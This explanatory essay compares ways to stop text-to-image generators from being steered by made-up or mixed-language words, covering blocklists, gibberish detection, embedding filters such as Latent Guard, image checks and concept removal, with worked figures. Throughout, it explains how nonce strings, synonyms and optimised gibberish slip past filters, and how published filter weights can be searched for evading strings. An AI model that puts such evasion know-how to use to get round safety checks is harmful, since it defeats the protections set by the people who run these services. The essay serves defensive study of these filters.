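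Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, measured how well a blocklist of 578 terms worked. They instructed a language model to write unsafe prompts that each contained a listed term, and then a harmless version of each prompt. The blocklist classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly. If every unsafe prompt did contain a listed term, the blocklist caught them all, and its only mistakes were refusing 39% of the harmless prompts. When synonyms replaced the listed terms, accuracy fell to 54.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

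Companies publish little about their checks. According to Liu and colleagues, Midjourney appeared to use a blocklist, and DALL-E 3 combined a blocklist with a language model and an image classifier.

### Correcting the spelling

A service can clean up a prompt before checking it against the blocklist. It can convert look-alike letters to Latin ones, delete invisible characters and change each unknown word to the nearest dictionary word within, say, two edits. This would catch *birdd*, *brid* and "bird" with a Cyrillic letter in it. LEAF makes the text encoder less sensitive to such errors but does not block prompts.

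*Uccoisegeljaros* is 12 edits from "birds", so a program with a limit of two edits doesn't match it to "birds". A limit of 12 would be useless because 12 edits can turn any word of up to 12 letters into "birds".

Even a limit of one edit causes some false refusals. "Byrd" and "Baird" are both one edit from "bird", so the service might refuse a request for a portrait of the composer William Byrd. It could exempt known names, but it would need a list of them.

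### Lists of permitted words

Millière suggested the more radical defence of refusing every prompt that contains a word missing from a comprehensive multilingual vocabulary. This would stop *uccoisegeljaros*, *Apoploe vesrreaitais* and almost any other made-up word, even if nobody knew what it produced. It would not stop unusual combinations of listed words. "Pegasus yorkshire wwii taken", the prompt found by a search that produced aircraft, might pass if the vocabulary includes place names and abbreviations.

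Millière himself objected that the rule would cause problems for prompts with proper names or typing errors. Compounds would also be a problem, because a vocabulary list can't include every compound a German speaker might form.

The cost depends on how rare hostile strings are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million prompts. Of these, 5% contain a name that is not on the list, 0.1% contain a hostile nonce string, and none contain both. The service then refuses

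50,000 + 1,000 = 51,000 prompts

Only about 2% of the refusals are correct. The service turns away 50 harmless prompts for every hostile one, before counting any typing errors.

The same calculation works for any check:

share of refusals that are correct = hd / (hd + bf)

Here h is the number of hostile prompts, d is the share of them the check catches, b is the number of harmless prompts, and f is the share of those it wrongly refuses. In the example, h is 1,000, d is 1, b is 999,000, and f is about 5%. For half of the refusals to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.1%.

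Adding names to the list helps, but perhaps not enough. If the service adds 90% of the missing names, false refusals fall to 5,000, but only one refusal in six is correct. People also invent names for characters, companies and pets, and no list can include those in advance.

The rule would be more useful as a first step than as a reason to refuse a prompt. The service could ask the user what an unknown word means, or send the 51,000 prompts to a slower and more accurate check.

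### Detecting gibberish

Instead of looking words up, a program can estimate how unusual their letters are. A simple version uses the probability of each letter given the one before it:

score = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the n pairs of neighbouring letters, and a high score means the word contains many rare pairs. This check would probably catch *wtxmtb*, the string of consonants that produced consistent pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

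*Uccoisegeljaros* is harder to catch because it consists of pieces of real words. It has 14 pairs of letters, and 13 of them are ordinary in English. The exception is "lj", where the German piece meets the Spanish one, and that pair also occurs in Ljubljana. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common pair adds 4 to the sum and a rare one 12. The results are:

| Word | Rare pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
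| *Uccoisegeljaros* | 1 of 14 | 4.6 |
| Szczecin, a Polish city | 3 of 7 | 7.4 |
| *Wtxmtb*, with every pair counted as rare | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |

Any threshold low enough to catch the bird string would also catch the Polish city name Szczecin. Training the detector on Polish would help with Szczecin, but the more languages it is trained on, the less likely it is to flag a mixture of them. Imitation names such as *Woldenbüchel*, which works because it looks like a German place name, are at least as hard to catch.

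A language model can estimate the probability of whole sequences of tokens instead of pairs of letters. This should work well against most strings from automatic search, which Cherepanova and Zou found to be about as improbable as random tokens. But a search that also optimizes for fluency can produce readable text. And many harmless prompts are lists of keywords, which look improbable compared with ordinary sentences.

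Averaging token scores over a long prompt hides a short nonce string. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary tokens score 4 each and tokens in the nonce string score 14. A prompt with 36 ordinary tokens and four nonce tokens then averages (36 × 4 + 4 × 14)/40 = 5, which is hardly unusual. The program can instead look for the short run of tokens with the highest average score, but then a single rare surname may be enough to trigger a refusal.

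### Trained text classifiers

A classifier learns from prompts that people or programs have labelled as forbidden or harmless. Wang, Li and colleagues (*InGuard*, 2026) trained classifiers on two multilingual text encoders, mE5 and mBERT, and tested them on 10,000 prompts in English and Chinese. The forbidden subjects included five cartoon characters, such as Doraemon, a blue robot cat. Some harmless prompts were deliberately close to the forbidden ones, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears".

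The mE5 classifier chose the right character category for 97.2% of the prompts, and the mBERT classifier did so for 96.1%. But across all the forbidden subjects, mE5 wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless prompts and mBERT wrongly flagged 13.1%.

We can learn little about made-up words from these results, because the forbidden prompts in the test were readable. A classifier for birds might recognise *uccoisegeljaros* if its encoder places the string near *uccelli* and *pájaros*. Developers could also generate thousands of macaronic bird words and add them to the training data. The classifier might then learn that "oise" and "jaros" in the same word suggest birds, but it might also start to reject prompts containing the Spanish surname Pajares.

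Another option is to ask a general language model whether a prompt is acceptable. A capable model might work out the four languages in *uccoisegeljaros*, but the result also depends on its instructions. To limit false refusals, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) instructs a detector of unsafe chat requests to classify unclear content as safe. Under that rule, a model that couldn't interpret *uccoisegeljaros* would let it through. The opposite rule would make the model block any word it couldn't interpret, which has the same problems as a list of permitted words.

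The measured rates of false alarms vary enormously with the test:

| Check | Harmless inputs | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| mE5 classifier | Image prompts, some close to forbidden ones | 8.0% |
| mBERT classifier | The same prompts | 13.1% |
| HERALD | Seven collections of requests to chat models | 1.1% to 1.4% on average |
| HERALD | Alpaca, one of those seven collections | 2.9% to 6.1% |
| PerceptGuard | 428 difficult pairs of images and texts | 42.5% |
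| Nemotron-Guard-3.5 | The same pairs | 78.3% |

The HERALD figures come from *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which tested HERALD with four language models. The average looks good partly because HERALD made no mistakes on collections of code and school mathematics, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests. The figures for Alpaca, a set of general instructions, are probably closer to how HERALD would perform in a public service.

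The last two rows come from *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026). In those pairs, the image or the text can look unsafe on its own, but the combination is harmless. For a service that forbids birds, a similar test might use pictures of paper cranes and prompts about badminton shuttlecocks. Few ordinary requests are that difficult to judge, so the rate for everyday prompts should be much lower.

Even a low rate of wrong refusals is a problem when hostile strings are rare. In the earlier example, a check that caught all 1,000 hostile strings but wrongly refused 1.2% of harmless prompts would refuse about 12,000 harmless prompts, and only 8% of its refusals would be correct. A service may accept these errors because a classifier also stops forbidden prompts written in plain language.

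In a 2026 paper for the AI conference AAAI, Ye and colleagues found that mixed-language strings could still get past several text filters and concept-removal methods.

### Checking the embedding

A filter can check the vectors that the text encoder passes to the image model, rather than checking the prompt's spelling. Latent Guard, built by Liu and colleagues, compares the prompt's embedding with the embeddings of a list of forbidden concepts.

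Comparing the CLIP embedding of the whole prompt with that of a concept such as "bird" doesn't work well, because the other words in the prompt also affect the prompt's embedding. Latent Guard therefore adds a small trained network to the text encoder. For each concept on the list, the network uses cross-attention, with the concept as the query and the prompt's tokens as the keys and values. In "a bird on a fence", the token "bird" should get most of the weight when the concept is "bird". The network produces one vector for the concept, h_c, and one for the prompt in relation to that concept, h_p.

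In training, each forbidden prompt has a harmless partner. For birds, the partner of "a bird on a fence" might be "a cat on a fence". Training moves the first prompt's vector towards the concept and the second one's away from it, so the network can't succeed by learning that fences go with birds. Once trained, it refuses a prompt if

1 − cos(h_c, h_p) < γ

for any concept on the list, where γ is a threshold that the service chooses.

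The two-dimensional vectors from the earlier CLIP example, (4, 3) for "bird" and (6, 8) for a nonce string, have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the distance between them is 0.04. If γ is 0.3, the filter blocks the string.

Liu and colleagues compared several checks on the same kinds of prompts. The last column covers prompts in which an automatic search had replaced each forbidden term with gibberish that had a similar CLIP embedding. Half of the prompts in every test were harmless.

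| Check | Accuracy with the forbidden term | With a synonym | With optimised gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Similarity of CLIP embeddings | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% |
| Similarity of BERT embeddings | 63.2% | 54.9% | 50.9% |
| Language model asked to judge | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

The language model did better on gibberish than on plain words. The harmless prompts were the same each time, so the whole difference must come from catching about 24 percentage points more of the forbidden ones. The model may have treated the gibberish itself as suspicious. If so, it might also flag unfamiliar names, and the test would not reveal this if the harmless prompts contained few of them.

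Latent Guard was also much faster, taking about one millisecond per prompt compared with 383 for the language model. The language model would take about 106 hours to check a million prompts one at a time, or about five and a half hours if it checked only the 51,000 with unlisted words.

The service can add a concept to Latent Guard's list without retraining. On 145 concepts outside its training data, its accuracy was almost the same, between 81.9% and 86.7%. But the list has to be thorough. When Liu and colleagues used only a tenth of the original concepts, accuracy on gibberish fell from 82.9% to 74.0%.

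An accuracy of about 83% is too low for a service that refuses prompts automatically. If the error rate were the same for harmless and forbidden prompts, the filter would refuse about 17% of harmless prompts. Lowering γ would reduce that percentage but let more forbidden prompts through.

The gibberish test also favoured Latent Guard, because the search had matched the strings to forbidden terms in CLIP's embedding space, the same space the filter used. Liu and colleagues did not test macaronic words, whose embeddings may be further from the intended concept.

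### When the filter and the generator have different encoders

A filter with its own encoder may encode a made-up word differently from the generator, just as two generators may. The difference matters little for "bird", which almost any encoder represents in roughly the same way, but much more for a string whose effect depends on accidents of training.

A filter can make mistakes if it interprets a made-up word differently from the image generator. For example, *Voiscellpajaraux* produced birds in DALL-E 2 and houses in DALL-E mini. If images of birds were forbidden, a filter that interpreted the word as DALL-E mini did would allow the prompt, and DALL-E 2 would then draw birds. A filter that interpreted it as DALL-E 2 did would block the prompt in DALL-E mini, even though it would only have produced houses.

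Using the generator's own encoder removes this source of disagreement. The classifier that Wang and colleagues recommend averages the vectors from the generator's text encoder and passes the result to a small network. They tested it with five current generators, including Qwen-Image and a version of FLUX.2. False alarm rates ranged from 3.8% to 6.6%, compared with 8.0% for the separate mE5 classifier.

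However, the comparison doesn't show that sharing the encoder caused the improvement. Most of the generators' encoders have between four and eight billion parameters, while the mE5 classifier has 282 million, so the larger encoders may have captured the prompts' meaning better. A fairer test would put a classifier based on one generator's encoder in front of another generator whose encoder is about as large. If the classifier worked nearly as well there as with its own generator, size would be the more likely explanation.

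Sharing an encoder also leaves several problems unsolved:

- The part that decides what is forbidden still learns from examples. If none of them resemble *uccoisegeljaros*, it may put the string on the wrong side of the line, even though the vectors are the generator's own.
- The filter may summarise the vectors differently from the image model. If a nonce string makes up six of a prompt's 40 tokens, its vectors are only 15% of the average, but the image model can give those six tokens nearly all the weight in one part of the picture.
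- Some generators have more than one encoder. A filter that examines only the T5 vectors in Stable Diffusion 3 would miss an effect that comes through CLIP.
- An attacker who can examine the filter can look for strings that avoid it. Liu and colleagues warn that people could use Latent Guard's published weights in this way.

The picture also depends on the random noise it starts from. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a test of 256 prompts, mostly from unsafe categories, with 16 random seeds each. About 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and 40% did with some seeds but not others. A filter that checks only the prompt has to accept or refuse it for every seed. If a filter were meant to block pictures of birds, and a string produced birds in four pictures out of 16, refusing the string would also block the 12 pictures without birds, while accepting it would allow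 the four with them.

### Rewriting the prompt instead of refusing it

A service that already uses a language model to expand prompts can use that step as a defence. If the model recognises *uccoisegeljaros* and writes "a flock of colourful birds", an ordinary blocklist that includes "birds" will catch the new text. The service can also tell the model to replace any word it doesn't recognise with a plain description based on the rest of the prompt. Someone whose prompt includes an unusual surname would then get a slightly wrong picture instead of a refusal.

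Rewriting a prompt works only if the new version replaces the original. If the service checks the new version but sends the original to the image model, the model can still draw the birds. A rewriting model might also mistake *uccoisegeljaros* for a name and copy it unchanged, and then the rewriting would achieve nothing.

Another approach changes the embeddings instead of the text. When Wang and colleagues' classifier flags a prompt as risky but not bad enough to refuse, their system subtracts the forbidden concept from the vectors of the tokens that seem responsible. In the two-dimensional example, the part of (6, 8) that lies along "bird" is (7.68, 5.76), and subtracting it leaves (−1.68, 2.24). This points in the same direction as (−3, 4), the invented vector for "house", so the generator might draw a house. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, and the rest of the prompt would usually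 have more influence on what replaces the bird.

For flagged prompts that had produced unsafe pictures, this step made 30% to 68% of the pictures safe, depending on the generator. It has no effect on strings that the classifier fails to flag. Simpler versions may not work at all. *No Safe Dose* reports that when a single "unsafe" direction was removed from every prompt, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 15.6% to 16.8%. *SafeText* (2025) describes a more permanent change, retraining the text encoder so that forbidden prompts get very different embeddings.

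Wang and colleagues compared complete systems that checked the picture as well as the prompt. The system with separate encoders and outright refusals blocked between 9.3% and 10.6% of harmless requests. The system built into the generator blocked or noticeably altered between 2.6% and 4.5%. Both allowed about the same small share of unsafe pictures. Changing risky prompts instead of refusing them all may explain part of the difference. But the systems also differed in other ways, including their thresholds, and Wang and colleagues say the comparison does not identify which part was responsible. They list resistance to adversarial rewriting as future work.

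Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCO*, describe a method that adds words to the end of a prompt. It starts only after an image classifier has flagged the first picture. To use it against birds, somebody would label 25 of the generator's pictures that contain birds and 25 that don't. A language model then proposes different ways to continue the prompt, one token at a time, and the generator draws a quick picture for each. The program scores each picture by

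J = (1 − λ) × (average similarity to pictures without birds) − λ × (average similarity to pictures with birds)

With the default λ of 0.5, a picture with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.1, and one with 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0. The program keeps the four best continuations after each token and stops after 12 tokens. Each flagged prompt requires 180 quick pictures and takes 72 to 140 seconds, depending on the generator and hardware.

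Across four attacks on eight systems, DiSCO reduced the average share of prompts that produced unsafe pictures from 32.9% to 18.8%. It never refuses a prompt, so it has no false-refusal rate. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to every prompt in a set of harmless captions, the pictures' CLIP scores fell by about 5%. In normal use, only prompts with a flagged picture would be affected. The added words occasionally dominated the picture, for instance by introducing Minions, the yellow cartoon characters.

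Much of DiSCO's benefit may come from simply adding words to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested 340 prompts whose first pictures had all been unsafe. With random continuations from the language model, 73.2% of the new pictures were still unsafe, compared with 63.1% with the continuations that DiSCO chose. Random continuations therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement without the slow search.

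DiSCO has a clear advantage against nonce strings because it doesn't have to interpret a word like *uccoisegeljaros*. It only has to detect the bird in the first picture and find words that make the next one less like a bird. Those words may not always be strong enough. Maus and colleagues' aircraft string, for example, still worked when "a picture of the ocean" followed it. DiSCO also won't start if the image classifier misses the bird in the first picture.

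## Checking the image and removing concepts from the model

A classifier that checks the finished picture can recognise a bird whether the user typed the made-up word *uccoisegeljaros*, a misspelling or plain English, while a prompt filter has to predict what the word will produce. Changing the model so that it cannot draw birds would also block them for any prompt. Both approaches handle made-up words better than prompt filters do, but classifiers make mistakes and it is hard to remove a concept from a model completely.

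### How an image classifier decides

A classifier for birds could work in four steps:

1. A program shrinks the picture to a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels.
2. A neural network trained on labelled pictures turns the pixels into a list of features, which respond to things like feathers or beaks.
3. A final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a number u. It then converts u into a score between 0 and 1, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). If u is 2, for example, p is about 0.88.
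4. The service refuses to show the picture if p reaches a chosen threshold.

The classifier can miss a bird or wrongly flag a picture without one. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In an invented example, five pictures of birds score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and five pictures without birds score 0.70 (a kite), 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Birds missed | False alarms |
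|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No threshold avoids both errors here, because the kite scores higher than two of the birds.

Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, trained a classifier to sort pictures into three classes: safe, nudity and violence. It correctly labelled 97% of the safe test pictures, 78% of those with nudity and 89% of those with violence. It therefore missed at most 22% of the nudity and 11% of the violence, since any picture it put in the wrong forbidden class would still be refused. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of safe pictures. As with prompt filters, that rate would still make most refusals wrong if forbidden pictures are rare.

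The test was probably easier than real use because it excluded borderline pictures. Another AI model, InternVL-3.5, labeled the pictures, and the researchers discarded those close to its decision boundary before they set aside the test set.

### Turning the picture back into words

Millière suggested instead mapping the finished picture to words in the shared embedding space and checking those words against a blocklist. This would not require training a classifier for each forbidden subject.

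With CLIP, the program would first compute an embedding for each word in a fixed vocabulary, say 5,000 common nouns. When the generator finishes a picture, CLIP's image encoder computes its embedding, and the program ranks the nouns by their cosine similarity to the picture. For a picture made with *uccoisegeljaros*, the program might return "sparrow", "finch", "branch" and "bird". The blocklist doesn't need to include the made-up word, because the program can only return words from its vocabulary. To forbid butterflies as well, the service would add a few words to the blocklist.

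If the program keeps only the top two words, the blocklist must include "sparrow" and "finch" as well as "bird". If it keeps 50, a picture of an empty tree may return "bird", because birds and trees often appear together in CLIP's training pictures.

CLIP also gives the whole picture one embedding, so a small bird in the corner of a street scene may hardly affect the ranking. The program could check nine overlapping pieces of the picture separately, but this would cause more false alarms. If each piece had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm for the whole picture would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%.

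A vision-language model could do a similar job by describing the picture in a sentence. That would probably handle small objects better, though it would take more computing time.

### Repairing a picture before it is finished

Once a picture is finished, a service can block it, edit it or generate another, as DiSCO does. Dhoot and colleagues built GuardPaint around their classifier, and it intervenes while the generator is still removing noise. Recognisable shapes usually appear after 70% to 80% of the steps, so they recommend checking only the last two steps.

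At each of these steps, the program turns the generator's compressed grid of numbers into a viewable picture and runs the classifier on it. If the picture seems safe, generation continues unchanged. Otherwise, the program uses a heat map from the classifier to mask the suspicious area, and a second image model redraws that area in five different ways. Each repair gets the score

u = (S − S₀ − 0.01)⁺ × B

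Here S is the safety score of the repaired picture, and S₀ is the score of the unrepaired one. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The paper describes B, which lies between 0 and 1, both as confidence that the forbidden content is gone and as a measure of how well the edges blend in. A repair also gets zero if its visual quality is too low or it no longer fits the prompt well enough.

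Suppose S₀ is 0.30 and one repair, which replaces the bird with leaves, has an S of 0.80 and a B of 0.9. Its score is 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.44. Another repair paints a grey patch and has an S of 0.95, but its poor visual quality reduces its score to zero. The program therefore puts the leaves into the picture and lets the generator continue. If all five repairs score zero, the program keeps the flagged picture unchanged, so a service would still need a final check.

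The part of the classifier that triggers a repair uses only the image, which helps against made-up words. But the test of whether a repair fits the prompt relies on a small text encoder, which may have no useful representation of *uccoisegeljaros*. The test could then reject a good repair.

Dhoot and colleagues tested GuardPaint with several sets of adversarial prompts. These are some of their results, where each row is a different combination of generator and prompt set:

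| Generator | Unsafe results without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8.25% | 1.94% | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.00% | 1.79% | 74% |
| SDXL | 5.25% | 3.92% | 25% |
| FLUX.1 | 4.25% | 2.44% | 43% |
| FLUX.1 | 8.25% | 6.99% | 15% |

The GuardPaint paper describes the SDXL result as near zero, but 3.92% is still three quarters of the original rate. Its figures without GuardPaint come from an existing benchmark rather than new tests, so differences in set-up could explain some of the smaller reductions.

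The repairs worked best on Stable Diffusion 1.5, perhaps because a version of that generator draws them. Scores for how well the pictures matched their prompts changed by no more than 0.05. On newer generators such as FLUX.1, however, failed repairs sometimes left blurred or incoherent areas.

A harmless picture requires only one run of the classifier per checked step. A repair adds 7 to 8 seconds per step on the two older generators and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1. In a test with ten adversarial prompts, each picture took an average total of 28 to 35 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 118 to 145 seconds on FLUX.1, depending on how many corrections the researchers allowed.

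### Blurring only part of the picture

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind DiSCO, describe a different kind of partial repair in *Disciplined Diffusion*. They present it as working during generation, but their algorithm edits a provisional picture that the generator has already finished.

The system starts with the prompt. It passes the prompt's CLIP embedding through a small trained network and compares the result with the 11 nearest forbidden examples and the 11 nearest harmless ones. If the prompt seems harmless, the user gets an ordinary picture without any further check. If not, the system divides the provisional picture into patches, adds noise to one patch at a time and measures how much this reduces the picture's similarity to the forbidden examples:

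Δ = max{0, S(x, r) − S(x̂, r)}

Here x is the provisional picture, x̂ is the same picture with noise in one patch, r is an average of the forbidden examples' embeddings and S is the similarity. Suppose a picture divided into four patches has a similarity of 0.30 to a set of bird examples. If noise in the top left patch reduces this to 0.18 and noise in any other patch leaves it between 0.29 and 0.31, the bird is probably in the top left. The system chooses the cut-off that best separates high values of Δ from low ones and blurs the patches whose Δ is above it.

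This method is less suited to made-up words than GuardPaint is, because it depends on an initial check of the prompt. If the network groups *uccoisegeljaros* with the harmless examples, the system never checks for the bird.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four sets of prompts meant to produce nudity. An automatic detector counted 96.7% to 99.7% fewer exposed body parts than without the defence. For one prompt set, the reduction was 99.5% in the main comparison but 92.8% in a later test of the system's components. With the default settings, a separate safety checker still classed the pictures for 14% to 20% of the prompts as harmful. Some of those may be false alarms, but the figures above 99% are probably too high.

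The defence had little effect on ordinary pictures. The average CLIP score for harmless captions was 24.45 with the defence and 24.56 without it. However, the researchers don't report how many harmless prompts the system flagged.

They also give no total running time. Checking the prompt takes milliseconds, but if the prompt is flagged, the system must decode a new version of the picture for every patch, or 64 versions for an 8 by 8 grid. They expect the extra time to be a small multiple of the time for one ordinary picture, which is hard to reconcile with their calling it negligible.

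### Leaving things out of the training data

Developers can also try to keep a subject out of the training images. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* lists removing unsafe, violent and low-quality images among its filtering steps. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful material in its training data.

These filters miss some pictures, as any classifier does. If a billion training pictures include ten million with birds and the filter misses 10% of those, a million pictures of birds remain. That is likely plenty for a model to learn from.

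Imagen 4's training captions might also affect how it responds to made-up words. Google used its Gemini models to write captions, which probably contain fewer typing errors, odd names and foreign words than captions from the web. An image model trained on them would have fewer chances to associate strange strings with pictures. But if its text encoder learned such associations from other data, a made-up word could still produce vectors close to those for an ordinary word.

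Filtering training data is harder when a single model handles both text and pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* is based on a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Google refers readers to the language model's card for information about the image model's training data. Developers could hardly remove every mention of birds from the training data if people also use the model to ask about birds.

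Even perfect filtering would not rule out every unwanted picture. Millière pointed out that a good model can combine individually harmless things. A model trained without any birds could still have learned about feathers from hats, wings from butterflies and beaks from the platypus. A prompt that combined these on a small animal might produce something very close to a bird.

This matters even more when a service forbids a combination. Suppose it doesn't want pictures of Doraemon, the blue robot cat. Removing every picture of him from the training data would still leave blue things, robots and cats, which the service has no reason to remove. A check on the finished picture can look for the forbidden combination, while a filter on the training data would have to remove at least one of its harmless parts.

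### Removing a concept from a trained model

Concept removal changes a model after training so that it no longer draws a given thing. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method from 2023, uses the same two noise predictions as guidance. It trains a copy of the model so that its prediction for a prompt c approaches

ε(z) − η [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

where ε(z, c) and ε(z) are the original model's predictions with and without the prompt, and η sets the strength of the removal. Guidance moves a picture towards the prompt, while this target moves it away. In the earlier guidance example, the predictions were 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it. If c is "bird" and η is 1, the new model learns to predict 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for "bird".

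But this training uses only the prompts that the developer chooses. The text encoder stays the same, so *uccoisegeljaros* still gives the same vectors. If those vectors are close enough to the ones for "bird", the removal may also affect the made-up word. If they are further away, the word may still produce birds, because the model can still draw feathers and beaks. An ordinary description that never mentions birds could do the same.

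Zhang and colleagues report that models trained to forget something often fail to do so when a prompt describes it in unfamiliar wording, which fits what Ye and colleagues found with mixed-language strings. Removal can also be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues cite a model trained to forget churches that no longer drew steeples but still drew the rest of the building recognisably.

A developer can train on more prompts or change more of the model, but this is more likely to damage other pictures. Removing birds, for example, could affect pictures of feathered hats or the wings of aeroplanes. The average CLIP score for harmless captions fell from 24.56 to 23.97 with ESD, a larger drop than with Disciplined Diffusion.

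Zhang and colleagues compare several kinds of defence. The last column gives the lowest and highest reduction in detected nudity across the four prompt sets.

| Defence | Where it acts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Training data | 47.5% to 66.4% |
| ESD | Model, using chosen prompts | 63.9% to 85.3% |
| SafeGen | Model, in layers that don't use the prompt | 92.7% to 99.4% |
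| Image checker | Finished picture | 71.2% to 74.7% |
| Disciplined Diffusion | Prompt, then finished picture | 96.7% to 99.7% |

The image checker's results varied by only 3.5 percentage points between prompt sets, compared with 21.4 for ESD, which makes sense if wording matters less to a check on the picture. SafeGen also did better than ESD on every set. It changes the layers through which parts of a picture influence each other, so it doesn't depend on a particular word.

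These results cover only one kind of content and one old generator, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 differs from the others in more than its training data. None of the tests used macaronic words.

### Several checks in one product

Companies usually combine these defences. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes several checks on each request, in addition to the filtering of the training data:

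1. Before the request reaches the image model, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies.
2. A monitor, which is a model trained to reason about both text and pictures, checks the prompt and any pictures that the user has supplied.
3. The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI described similar stages for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, with text classifiers as the first check. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, so some details may have changed since version 2.5.

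OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures:

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. The "Blocked" column covers all the checks together, so we can't tell how many pictures the final check caught. OpenAI doesn't report how well the system handles made-up words or how often it refuses harmless requests.

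Google provides less detail about how its checks fit together. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* card says internal safety and responsibility teams were involved in the model's development. A post on Google's developer forum, *Nano Banana Pro*, suggests that at least one Google product also checks pictures. In it, a user who works in the clothing industry complains that an image safety filter keeps blocking ordinary fashion pictures. This is only one account, but it shows how false alarms can affect a legitimate business.

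The benefit of a second check depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that a prompt filter and an image classifier each miss 10% of forbidden requests. The share that passes both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

If the filter and the classifier each miss 10% of the requests they should block, and their errors are independent, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of those requests get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 10% get past both, so the second check adds nothing. If the classifier misses 40% of what the filter lets through, 4% get past both.

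A blocklist and a spelling corrector are likely to fail together on *uccoisegeljaros*, because both work with its letters. A blocklist and an image classifier should fail together less often, since an odd spelling doesn't make the bird in the picture harder to recognise. OpenAI's second and third checks are between these two cases. They use the same monitor, which may misapply a rule in the same way both times, but the third check adds the finished picture as evidence.

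The checks also may not fail independently when someone makes repeated attempts. A person who submits many strings and keeps the ones that work is selecting the cases that every check misses.

Each extra check can also add false alarms. If two checks each wrongly refuse 3% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they wrongly refuse about 5.9% (1 − 0.97²).

Even low error rates produce many errors on a popular service. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its image models, though nobody has independently audited this figure. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is as difficult as those in OpenAI's test. At the Sunburst model's rate of 1.09%, users would see about 3,270 unsafe images a week. If the checks wrongly refused just 0.1% of harmless requests, they would block about 3 million harmless requests a week.
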